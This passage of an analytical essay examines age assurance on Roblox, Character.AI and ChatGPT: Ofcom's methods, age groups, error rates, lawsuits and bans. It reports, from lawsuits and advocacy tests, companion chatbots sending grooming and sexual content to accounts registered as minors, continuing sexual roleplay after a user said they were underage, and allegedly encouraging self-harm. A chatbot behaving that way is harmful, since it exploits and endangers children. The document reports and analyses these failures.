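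Ofcom has ruled out age inference for enforcing the ban. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* explains that a model can infer a child's age only after the child has signed up and used the service for long enough. By then the child has already had the account the ban was supposed to prevent.

The government also asked Ofcom which methods could establish whether someone is at least 16. Ofcom answered on 29 October 2026 in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). Four of the seven methods remain: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and face scans. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that credit cards, mobile operators' records and email-based checks were excluded because they show only that someone is at least 18. Ofcom again rejected self-declaration.

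Ofcom also rejected parental consent, because some parents may give a false age to help their children get round the restrictions (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip*).

Face scans will probably need a challenge age above 18 to enforce a limit of 16. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would then have to prove their age another way. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of this age group has photo ID, which leaves nearly 100,000 teenagers without it, given roughly 800,000 people in each year of age. About 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account, but this may not help those without photo ID. Geist notes that all four methods depend on photo ID, either directly or as a fallback.

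Many adults will also have to prove their age, according to Stanciuc, though platforms may infer some adults' ages from their past activity. Inference is more reliable for long-standing accounts, because 15 years of activity gives a model much more evidence than a new account does.

The UK government's June 2026 plan would also prevent under-18s from using AI chatbot services that primarily offer sexualised content. Because the age limit is 18, services could still enforce it with credit cards and the other adult-only checks.

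## Roblox: when an adult is placed among children

A service that is unsure of a user's age can safely place him in the minors' tier if the tier only controls what he can see. An adult placed there by mistake loses some lawful material, as on a chatbot that takes him for a teenager. But if the tier controls whom users can talk to, the same choice may put a 35-year-old man in a chat with 11-year-olds.

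Roblox is an online platform where people play games that other users have built. It had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*. It admits both adults and children as young as 5, so it can't protect children from adult strangers by keeping either group out.

### What a false birthdate gives an adult

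Roblox began offering age verification in 2021, according to heise online's *Roblox*, but most users could chat without it until January 2026. Before that, the platform relied heavily on the ages users declared. Users under 13 couldn't chat outside games without a parent's permission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports, and Roblox filtered their messages more strictly.

Suppose a 35-year-old registers as an 11-year-old under those rules. He gets the stricter filter and can't chat outside games, but he can still start a conversation inside one. If he tells another player that he is 11, nothing on his account shows otherwise.

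Adults who claim to be children are probably rare on Roblox. When Roblox began checking ages, it found that its users were younger than their declared ages had suggested, according to PPC Land, so most false birthdates must have overstated the user's age. But an adult who claims to be a child on a children's platform is much more likely than other adults to want something from children.

By early 2026 Roblox faced more than 80 lawsuits over alleged child abuse and grooming, according to KQED's *Send Pics?*, an interview with the USA Today reporter Rachel Hale. The plaintiffs allege that the company markets its games to children and enables predators to contact them. Louisiana, Texas and Kentucky have also sued, and Florida's attorney general has issued criminal subpoenas.

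One mother told Hale that a stranger had approached her 13-year-old daughter through in-game chat. He offered her a way to earn Robux, the platform's currency, but said she had to move to the messaging app Discord to do it. There he asked for sexual images and videos.

A filter for sexual language would probably have let the offer of Robux through, and the later messages were sent on another company's service. To prevent this kind of contact, Roblox would have had to block the stranger's first message, which would have required knowing that he was an adult.

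### Six age groups

In November 2025, Roblox (2025) announced that anyone who wanted to chat would have to pass an age check. The check was voluntary at first, then became compulsory in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in early December, and worldwide in January 2026. Users take a video selfie, and software from the company Persona estimates their age from it. Those aged 13 or over can show an identity document instead. People who refuse can still play, but can't chat.

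Roblox then assigns each user to one of six age groups: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 or over. In a letter to Ofcom in spring 2026, Roblox listed who could chat with whom inside games.

| User's age group | Can chat with |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody, unless a parent turns chat on; then users under 13 |
| 9–12 | Users under 16 |
| 13–15 | Users aged 9–17 |
| 16–17 | Users aged 13–24 |
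| 18 and over | Users aged 16 and over |

Users can also chat with "trusted friends", people they know who are outside these age ranges. The last two rows don't quite match, since a 30-year-old appears to be allowed to talk to a 17-year-old, but not the other way around. Presumably the narrower limit applies.

The ranges overlap so that a 15-year-old can still chat with a friend who turns 16, but the overlap also lets some minors chat with adults. Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) describes the aim as keeping adults away from children under 16. When the worldwide rollout began, users could chat only with the groups next to their own, so a 17-year-old could talk to people up to age 20. By the time of the letter, that limit had risen to 24.

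### Errors in both directions

Roblox cites a laboratory test in which the age estimates for under-18s were off by an average of 1.4 years. Some of Roblox's age groups span only two or three years, so an error of that size can put someone in the wrong group.

Within a week of the worldwide launch, users were reporting such mistakes. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck*, which summarises a Wired investigation, mentions a 23-year-old placed in the 16–17 group and an 18-year-old placed in the 13–15 group. According to the table above, that 18-year-old could chat with 9-year-olds. The 23-year-old objected to being put in a chat with children. Hale, who was 24, tried the scan twice, and both times it estimated her age as 18 to 20.

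With the made-up error figures used earlier to explain challenge ages, the software would put about a third of people who had just turned 19 below 18, and about 12% below 16. It would put fewer than 0.3% of 25-year-olds below 18. So most adults the system misplaces by accident are probably very young adults.

The system also placed children among adults. Some children fooled the scan with disguises or images of other people. In other cases, parents completed the check for their child, and Roblox put the child in the group for users aged 21 or over. A 10-year-old placed there can chat with adults but not with other 10-year-olds.

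Both errors therefore put adults and children in the same chat. This makes a challenge age less useful here than on a pornography site, where failing the check only keeps an adult out. If Roblox treated everyone who looked under 21 as a minor, fewer children would end up among adults, but many more 19-year-olds would end up among children. A challenge age helps here only if users who fail it can't chat with anyone until they provide better evidence.

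An error in a contact tier also affects more people. When a service wrongly shows a child adult content, it mainly harms that child, but an adult in a children's chat group can reach every child in it. If a share *q* of the users in the children's groups are adults, the probability that a child who chats with *n* randomly chosen strangers meets at least one adult is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, the probability is about 18% after 20 strangers and 63% after 100. Most of those adults would mean no harm, but one who is looking for children can approach many of them.

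### Who asks for a correction

If the scan places an adult in too young an age group, they can show an identity document to correct it. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) describes two other remedies that the company added soon after launch. Users aged 18 or over can redo the check once, and parents can correct a child's age once through parental controls.

These remedies work for people who want to be in the right age group. The 23-year-old who doesn't want to talk to children has a good reason to upload a passport, although some users worry about handing over a document. KQED notes that hackers stole nearly 70,000 images of identity documents from a Discord contractor in 2025. An adult who wants to talk to children won't report the mistake. As honest users correct their ages, fewer adults will remain in the children's groups, but a larger share of them will be there on purpose.

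Children may also like being assigned the wrong age. Hale described parents whose 12-year-olds were freed from parental controls because the scan had estimated their age as 15. The parents found this hard to reverse unless the child cooperated.

Roblox compares users' behaviour with their listed ages to find people who won't report themselves. If someone listed as a young child plays like a teenager or an adult, the system prompts them to complete another age check. This is a sensible use of age inference, because the inference doesn't have to establish anyone's age by itself. But Roblox's announcement doesn't give the share of misplaced adults the system finds, and a model that detects adult patterns of play may miss an adult who spends his time in children's games.

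### Children's accounts for sale

An adult can avoid the scan by getting an account that a child has already had checked. Wired found eBay sellers offering accounts checked as belonging to minors as young as 9, some for as little as $4, according to 9to5Mac. eBay told Wired that it was removing the listings for breaking its rules, MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* reports.

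The reports don't show how many people bought such accounts, or why. A more accurate scan wouldn't solve the problem, because the child who was scanned may really have been 9. Roblox checks the age of whoever is in front of the camera, then applies the result to anyone who later uses the account. In its letter to Ofcom, the company acknowledged that people can get round its rules by using someone else's account or sharing a device with a relative. Its main defences are behavioural signals and repeat checks.

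The sale price also gives a rough idea of how much the check hinders a determined adult. Under self-declaration, a child's account cost him nothing. Four dollars isn't much more, though he also has to find a seller and risks losing the account at the next check.

Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, rejected the claim that the technology wasn't working. He said that tens of millions of users had completed the check and that nobody should expect a flawless system overnight. That is a fair answer to a few embarrassing examples, which are weak evidence of the overall error rate. It is a less convincing answer to the sale of accounts, which scanning more faces won't prevent. In spring 2026, Roblox told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect of the checks.

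### Contact outside the chat window

Even when every user's age is correct, a chat rule protects children only where it applies. In February 2026, Australia's eSafety Commissioner announced it would test nine commitments Roblox had made the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Under Australian Scrutiny Amid Child-Grooming Concern* (2026). One was to stop adults from contacting under-16s without a parent's consent.

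eSafety found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without that consent. Adults and children could also reply to each other's posts on forums outside the games. Anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile and list of connections, which could help an adult choose whom to approach.

In August 2026 Roblox gave the regulator a court-enforceable undertaking to close these gaps within three months. It also agreed to pay for an independent audit of its safety measures, including age estimation. The undertaking lasts three years (Sinha, 2026, *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia*). Roblox maintained that it was already meeting its legal obligations, and a spokesman told The Nightly that it had delivered on its earlier commitments (*Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety*, 2026).

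The audit could be more informative than anything published so far, particularly if it measures how many adults are in the children's groups. Neither the average error in years nor the number of users who have completed a check shows that.

### Two defaults for a user of unknown age

In June 2026 Roblox introduced two restricted types of account worldwide, Roblox Kids for ages 5 to 8 and Roblox Select for ages 9 to 15. Both limit users to games that have passed extra reviews. The standard account, for users aged 16 or over, requires an age check. Roblox (2026) sets out what happens to everyone else:

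| Evidence of age | Account | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Declared age of 5–8 | Kids | Off |
| Declared age of 9 or over | Select | Off |
| Checked age of 5–8 | Kids | Off, but a parent can turn it on |
| Checked age of 9–15 | Select | Opens up gradually with age |
| Checked age of 16 or over | Standard | On |

A declared age still affects which games a user can play. A 7-year-old who claims to be 30 gets a Select account, which includes slightly more mature games than she should have. A real 30-year-old who hasn't taken the age check gets the same account and can't play the games for older players. Neither mistake is very serious, so Roblox can accept weak evidence of age here.

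Declaring an age, whatever it is, doesn't give a Roblox user access to chat. If Roblox had treated unchecked users as children for contact as well as content, the 30-year-old would have been able to talk to 12-year-olds. The minors' tier is the safe default for content when a user's age is unknown, but neither tier is safe for contact with strangers, because in either one the user might harm someone or be harmed.

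This also changes the incentive to lie about age. A false birthdate gets a child into a few more games, but it doesn't let an adult chat with children. An adult who wants to do that now has to get past an age check or get hold of someone else's account.

The new accounts also reduce the harm from small errors in the scan. Parents can now manage chat settings until their child turns 16, so they keep that control even if the scan estimates that a 12-year-old is 15. They still lose other controls, such as screen-time limits, once the account's listed age reaches 13.

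Keeping chat off for everyone who hasn't taken the age check silences mostly harmless users. By August 2026, 57% of daily users had completed the check, according to Outlook Respawn, up from 45% at the end of January. That left more than four in ten unable to chat. Roblox is aiming for 90%. In January, one developer posted a graph showing that the share of players using chat had fallen from around 90% to 36.5%, and other developers complained that their games felt lifeless.

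The policy may also have driven users away. Roblox had 9% fewer daily users in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports that the safety and moderation tools had damaged engagement. But two hit games had inflated the 2025 figures, so the age checks may not account for the whole decline.

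Some players who can't chat on Roblox will talk elsewhere. If they move to an app that doesn't separate users by age, they lose Roblox's age groups, filters and monitoring. The man who approached the 13-year-old wanted her to move to such an app.

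## Character.AI: from a separate teen model to a ban on open-ended chat for minors

Users of a companion chatbot mostly talk to a machine, so the main danger to children is what the chatbot writes to them, and adults in the children's tier are less of a danger than on Roblox.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes AI companions as conversational systems designed to sustain a social relationship through personalisation, memory and emotionally responsive language. People use them as friends, mentors, romantic partners or listeners.

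Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and has more than 20 million monthly users. Users create "characters" by writing a name, a description and some sample dialogue. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the AI model then uses this definition and the chat history to predict what the character would say next. By August 2025 the service reportedly had over 100 million characters, including celebrities, cartoon heroes and self-described therapists.

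Character.AI set a minimum age of 13 and asked new users for a birthdate, which it didn't check. It had no separate model for teenagers until late 2024, so the birthdate mainly decided who could open an account.

### The first lawsuits and the teen model

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. No court has decided whether those allegations are true. Checking his age would have changed little, because the service allowed 14-year-olds and had no separate model for teens at the time.

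In December 2024 a second lawsuit alleged that Character.AI had caused two minors in Texas severe physical and mental harm. That week the company announced a separate model for users under 18. It wanted to make sensitive or suggestive replies rarer, even when a user tried to prompt them, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

The teen tier had several safeguards. Its model steered away from romantic or suggestive exchanges. Classifiers, programs that label text as acceptable or not, then screened the model's replies more strictly than on the adult tier. Character.AI also screened what users typed and let teenagers choose from only some of the characters. The company's terms, quoted by the policy archive ConductAtlas, describe filters that remove characters "related to sensitive or mature topics".

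In March 2025 the company added a report for parents, showing their child's daily time on the service and the characters the child talked to most. It didn't include the conversations. Parents got the report only if the teenager invited them, which a child who had claimed to be 19 was unlikely to do.

The whole tier depended on the birthdate. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* notes that the company's promises at this stage included no age verification.

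### Harmful replies to declared minors

A teen tier is harder to build for a chatbot than for a video site, because a chatbot writes something new each time and the filter has to judge it immediately. If one reply in 50 would be unsuitable for a teenager and the filters catch 95% of those, one reply in 1,000 still gets through. A teenager who reads 200 replies a day would see one about every five days, and a million such teenagers would see 200,000 a day. The failures would probably cluster, because a character written as a jealous boyfriend will keep producing the same kind of reply.

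Outside tests suggest the real filters did much worse. ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, published *Darling Please Come Back Soon* in September 2025. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters from accounts registered as children aged 13 to 17. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions.

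Both groups campaign for tighter rules, and an adult posing as a 13-year-old may steer a conversation differently than a real child would. The count is per hour, so it doesn't measure the share of all replies that were harmful. But even if a stricter reviewer rejected nine in ten cases, more than one an hour would remain.

In April 2025, Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, had rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. The Kentucky Attorney General cites this assessment in alleging that the chatbots made sexual remarks to children and trivialised self-harm and substance abuse.

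The accounts in the September test listed their users as minors, so better age checks wouldn't have prevented the failures and would only have moved more children into a tier that didn't work well.

### How many minors were in the adult tier?

By 13 March 2025, Americans had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts, and more than 2.1 million of those had a declared age under 18. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the figures come from the company's own records, by way of Kentucky's lawsuit and the court notice from other states that the article reports on.

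About 10% of the accounts therefore belonged to declared minors. The number of minors who claimed to be adults depends on the true share of minors, which isn't known. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that no adult claimed to be a minor.

| True share of accounts held by minors | Minors with adult accounts | Share of minors who gave an adult age | Minors as a share of the adult tier |
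|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.1 million | 35% | 6% |
| 20% | 2.2 million | 51% | 11% |
| 30% | 4.4 million | 68% | 22% |

These figures count accounts rather than children, and some people have several accounts. If the true share of minors was 20%, which doesn't seem far-fetched for a service full of cartoon characters, the adult tier would have held slightly more minors than the teen tier.

### The ban and the search for minors

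On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having "open-ended" chats with its characters by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reports. Open-ended chat, meaning back-and-forth conversation, was the main use of the service. Until the November deadline, minors could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to reduce in stages.

Teenagers could still make videos and images, reread their old chats and use a new feature called Stories, in which they set up scenarios between characters.

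The company introduced age checks at the same time. They work as a waterfall:

1. An in-house tool estimates whether a user is under 18 from account data and behaviour. Futurism's *Scratch That* reports that it analyses users' chats, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* that it considers which characters they choose.
2. If the tool predicts that a user is under 18, the company moves the account to the restricted version at once, according to an employee whom the technology site PiunikaWeb cites.
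3. A user who disagrees can take a selfie, from which the company Persona estimates their age.
4. If the selfie doesn't settle it, Persona asks for an identity document. Character.AI says it never sees these documents.

This design is attractive because most adults never have to prove their age. OpenAI chose a similar one for ChatGPT. It has the same weakness as age inference on social media. A child who claims to be 19 starts in the adult tier unless the company withholds chat until the tool has estimated their age.

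The checks also rolled out slowly. In late November 2025, users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand, along with some American adults, reported that they hadn't seen any, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Some adults may have seen no check because the tool had already classified them correctly, but PiunikaWeb describes the rollout as limited to the United States at that point.

In January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chats by entering a fake birthdate. The state also alleged that Stories let minors create explicit romantic and violent scenes. If that is right, the company had reduced the problem of writing safe content for teenagers but not eliminated it.

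### What teenagers wrote about companions

Namvarpour and colleagues studied what young people write about these chatbots on Reddit. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and searched them for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. They then used an AI model to pick out posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written. They grouped the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts by 3,523 users, into 53 topics. The posts are about several services, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT.

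Nobody verified the ages of the people studied. The search also favoured people with strong feelings about chatbots, so the study can't show how common any experience is among teenagers, though it is better evidence of the kinds of experience that occur.

In one reported case, a chatbot began flirting during a roleplay. The user said they were underage, but the chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact with the user's character. The study doesn't give the age listed on the user's account, so the user may have been a minor in the adult tier.

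A statement like that is also a self-declared age, and it is more credible than the birthdate given at sign-up. A user who types "I'm 15" to stop a sexual conversation has little reason to lie, while a user who enters an adult birthdate gains access by doing so. A service could respond to the statement by moving the account to the minors' tier until the user proves they are an adult. Some adults would trigger this while playing a teenage character, but a service should stop sexual roleplay with a 15-year-old character anyway.

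Other users objected to age restrictions. Some supported limits on sexual material but thought a total restriction also took away comfort and creative writing. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another feared being hacked or identified, so they left a platform that had put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan.

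The objection deserves some weight, particularly for teenagers who had nobody else to talk to. But feeling helped by a companion doesn't show that it did the user good, and the same collection includes people who gave up sleep, schoolwork and friends for it. One described having a panic attack when the site was unavailable. Such accounts are a reason to worry about dependence, but also to avoid cutting users off abruptly, and Character.AI gave its teenage users less than four weeks' notice.

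### When a ban protects more than a teen tier

Under a ban, the company no longer has to make millions of unpredictable conversations safe for a 14-year-old, which it had apparently failed to do. But the ban's effectiveness depends almost entirely on identifying which users are minors.

The ban also gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age. Under the old rules, a 15-year-old who gave her real birthdate got a tamer chatbot. Now she can't use open-ended chat at all, while a classmate who claimed to be 19 keeps full access unless the tool catches him. Teenagers who already have accounts can open new ones with a false birthdate, and losing their chat history may not deter them much. Users in the Reddit study described copying old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and one used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the platform during an outage.

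Whether the ban does more good than harm depends on how many respond this way. Let *h* be the average harm to a minor on the teen tier and *H* the average harm on the adult tier. Suppose a share *s* of the declared minors move to the adult tier without detection and the rest stop using chatbots. Average harm in this group was *h* before the ban and is *sH* after it, so the ban helps if

*s* < *h* / *H*.

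If the teen tier was half as harmful as the adult tier, the ban helps unless more than half of the declared minors move to the adult tier. If it was only a tenth as harmful, the ban backfires once more than a tenth move, which would be about 210,000 of the 2.1 million American accounts. The case for a ban is therefore stronger the more harmful the teen tier was relative to the adult tier. The 669 harmful interactions suggest that *h* was high, but calculating the ratio would require the same test on adult accounts.

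This leaves out any benefit teenagers got from the chatbots and the harm to those who switch to a less careful service. It also leaves out the minors whom the new tool finds in the adult tier, but finding them justifies age checks rather than the ban, because Character.AI could have run the same checks and moved those minors to a teen model.

The Reddit study gives a rough idea of how well writing reveals age. In a test on 1,000 posts, its classifier found 74% of those labelled as teenagers' and wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the others. If Character.AI's tool had the same rates and minors held 20% of American accounts, it would find about 1.6 million of the 2.2 million minors in the adult tier, miss nearly 600,000, and restrict around 280,000 adults.

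The company's tool could do better because it has months of conversation to work with instead of a single post, or worse because the Reddit users weren't trying to hide their ages. A teenager who knows that the tool analyzes her chats can stop mentioning homework. As more minors learn to do this, those still in the adult tier will be the hardest for the tool to detect.

I think the ban was justified as an emergency measure, given how the teen tier performed in tests. It would be much stronger if new users had to pass an age check before their first open-ended chat. Without one, the service still accepts a typed birthdate as proof of adulthood when a child has the most reason to lie about it.

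### Lawsuits, bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Because the cases never went to trial, no jury weighed the evidence about the chatbots.

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January, in the first chatbot-harm case by an American state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A newly unredacted version of the complaint, which appeared in October, alleges that in 2025 chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) couldn't reproduce the behaviour after the company had added safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, but a reporter's brief trial is very different from a distressed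 teenager's months of conversation. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In its post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid.

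Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any buyer should, among other conditions, keep limits on minors' open-ended chats and use age checks that don't rely only on declared birthdates. They pointed out that the ban was voluntary and a buyer could drop it at any time. A buyer hoping to recover the cost of the purchase might be tempted to drop it, since the ban removed some of the service's users.

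The states are also worried about the stored conversations, which include what users told the chatbots about their mental health. By 25 November, the states were trying to stop the company from auctioning the chat histories (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). Officials said the sale would include explicit conversations with children.

False birthdates make this harder to fix. If the company sorted its records by declared age and withheld the minors' chats, it would still sell the chats of every child who had claimed to be an adult. According to Bot Mutiny, the states told the court that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data". The company could run its age tool over the old chats to find more of these children, but it would miss some, and it would have to analyse everyone's private conversations again. The states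 have asked for a simpler remedy, which is to give all users a chance to delete their data before any sale. That protects children whatever birthdate they gave, if they hear about it in time.

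## ChatGPT: guessing age when the declared birthdate may be false

Like Character.AI, ChatGPT at first accepted users' birthdates without checking them. According to CBS News, a new user only had to enter a date that made them at least 13, and OpenAI did not verify the date or a parent's consent.

On 16 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would stop relying on the declared birthdate alone. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described a system that would estimate whether a user was over or under 18 and assign the matching tier. If the system was unsure or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience", and adults could then prove their age. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company might ask for ID in some cases or countries. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but said it was worth making, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT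 could ask to see your ID*.

The rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the EU due to follow within weeks.

### What the prediction uses

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also mentions the general topics a user talks about. No single signal proves much, but an account that is used for homework questions every weekday evening and is inactive from nine to three looks like a pupil's.

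ChatGPT still uses the declared age in two ways. Users who say they are 13 to 17 go straight into the teen tier, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. For users who say they are adults, the declared age is one input to the model, and if it is false, the other signals have to outweigh it.

An account may spend months in the adult tier and then move to the teen tier when more information changes the model's age estimate. The user keeps the account and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

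### Adults in the teen tier

Adults started complaining during testing and continued through the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were put in the teen tier, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions about teenage subjects may have been the reason. One Reddit user called the feature a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Another threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Some feared that OpenAI would train its models on the pictures.

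These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often. OpenAI's January announcement gives no error rate for adults or for minors.

An adult can leave the teen tier by sending a live selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, which also checks ages for Roblox and Character.AI. The requirements vary by country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. In January, TechRadar described a yes-or-no result instead. Adults who refuse the check can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on.

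In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast way to confirm their age. But according to the help page, users moved out of the adult tier by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account is eligible. For a while the mobile apps showed the verification option to people who couldn't use it.

Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults can therefore avoid having their behaviour analysed by submitting one selfie or document. But this also makes face-scan errors hard to correct. Suppose the model correctly flags a 17-year-old who claimed to be 19, and he responds with a selfie. With the error figures assumed earlier for face scans and a pass mark of 18, he has about a one-in-three chance of passing, which would exempt him from further age prediction.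 OpenAI could reduce this risk by exempting only users who show a document, or by using a challenge age for selfies.

### When an account turns 18

OpenAI is gradually introducing automatic moves from the teen tier to the adult tier. According to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the user gets about a week's notice and a reminder near the date, and a parent with a linked account also gets a notice. The teen protections then switch off, the link to the parent's account ends, and the parent stops receiving safety alerts.

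That is reasonable for someone who really is turning 18, but a child who joined at 11 by claiming to be 13 could be moved at 16. OpenAI says it uses "age-related information" to decide when an account moves, so the prediction model may prevent some of these early moves, but in the other cases the child has to object.

Only the teenager can do that, by verifying their age through Persona. A parent who receives the notice and knows that her son is 16 can't verify it for him. OpenAI advises her to talk to him about doing it. He would have to take a selfie or find an identity document to keep restrictions he may be glad to lose. If he verifies his age after the move, he and his mother may also need to link their accounts again.

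The present rule ignores parents, who are the people most likely to know a child's age. OpenAI could pause the move to adult status when a parent objects, and lift the pause as soon as the user proves they are 18. Some parents would object just to keep control of a child who had in fact turned 18, and an adult's conversations about sex or mental health shouldn't trigger a message to their mother. But the pause would affect only a few real 18-year-olds, and only briefly.

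### The 12% error and the adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The mode depended on age prediction to keep minors out.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the prediction model had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the report, adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* takes its 12% figure from the same newspaper report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%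 in internal testing, which it describes as the share of all users the model could misclassify. The 12% figure is more useful here because it covers only minors.

OpenAI postponed the mode in early March 2026, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The age error was one of several reasons. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the mode in January, warning of unhealthy emotional dependence. Some investors thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and the age error added to that worry. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, a problem that knowing every user's age would not have solved.

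OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Postponing the mode limited the harm from each mistake without reducing the number of mistakes, because the same model has been assigning users to tiers since January. A 14-year-old placed in the adult tier misses the teen protections, but she doesn't get a chatbot designed to write erotica with her.

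### What the error rates mean for a billion users

If ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and misclassifies 12% of them as adults, 12 million minors are in the adult tier.

Estimating the number of adults in the teen tier requires assuming that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users, which fits OpenAI's claim of more than 1 billion weekly users overall, and that the model misclassifies 5% of those adults as minors. It would then restrict 45 million adults, and only about two-thirds (66%) of the 133 million people in the teen tier would be minors.

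A 5% error among adults produces so many mistakes because there are nine adults for every minor. In general, if minors make up a share *m* of users, the model misses a fraction *b* of them, and it wrongly restricts a fraction *a* of adults, minors make up

*m*(1 − *b*) / (*m*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*a*)

of the teen tier. On a service where half the users were minors, the same two error rates would give a teen tier that was about 95% minors.

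The adult tier looks much better by this measure. Of its 867 million people, 12 million, or 1.4%, are minors. A company could truthfully say that nearly 99% of the users in its adult tier are adults, even though one in eight of its minors is in that tier.

OpenAI can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A model like this typically scores each account by how much it looks like a minor's, and the company restricts every account above some threshold. Lowering the threshold correctly restricts more minors but also wrongly restricts more adults. The table shows the effect, assuming that adults' and minors' scores each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the two averages are far enough apart to give the errors of 5% and 12% in the second row.

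| Adults wrongly restricted | Minors left in the adult tier | Minors as a share of the teen tier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (18 million) | 22% (22 million) | 81% |
| 5% (45 million) | 12% (12 million) | 66% |
| 10% (90 million) | 6% (6 million) | 51% |
| 20% (180 million) | 2% (2 million) | 35% |

Each step down the table restricts more adults per extra minor protected than the one before. Going from 2% to 5% restricts about three more adults for each extra minor, going from 5% to 10% about eight, and going from 10% to 20% about 24. Only a better model or better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

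Restricting eight adults for every child may still be worthwhile, because a restricted adult can keep using ChatGPT for work and can usually lift the restrictions with a selfie. Adults who can't or won't prove their age are worse affected. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on the free tier and the cheaper Go subscription may see advertisements, and teenagers see none. OpenAI therefore loses any advertising revenue from an account it moves to the teen tier. This gives the company some reason to keep the threshold high, though there is no evidence that it has acted on this incentive.

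The press reports also don't make clear how much the model improves on a typed birthdate, because the 12% could cover all minors or only those who claimed to be adults. If 22% of ChatGPT's minors gave an adult birthdate, in line with Ofcom's 2024 figure for social media, relying on birthdates alone would put 22 million minors in the adult tier. The model would miss 12 million of them if the 12% covers all minors, but only about 2.6 million if it covers just those who claimed to be adults.

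### A week as a 13-year-old

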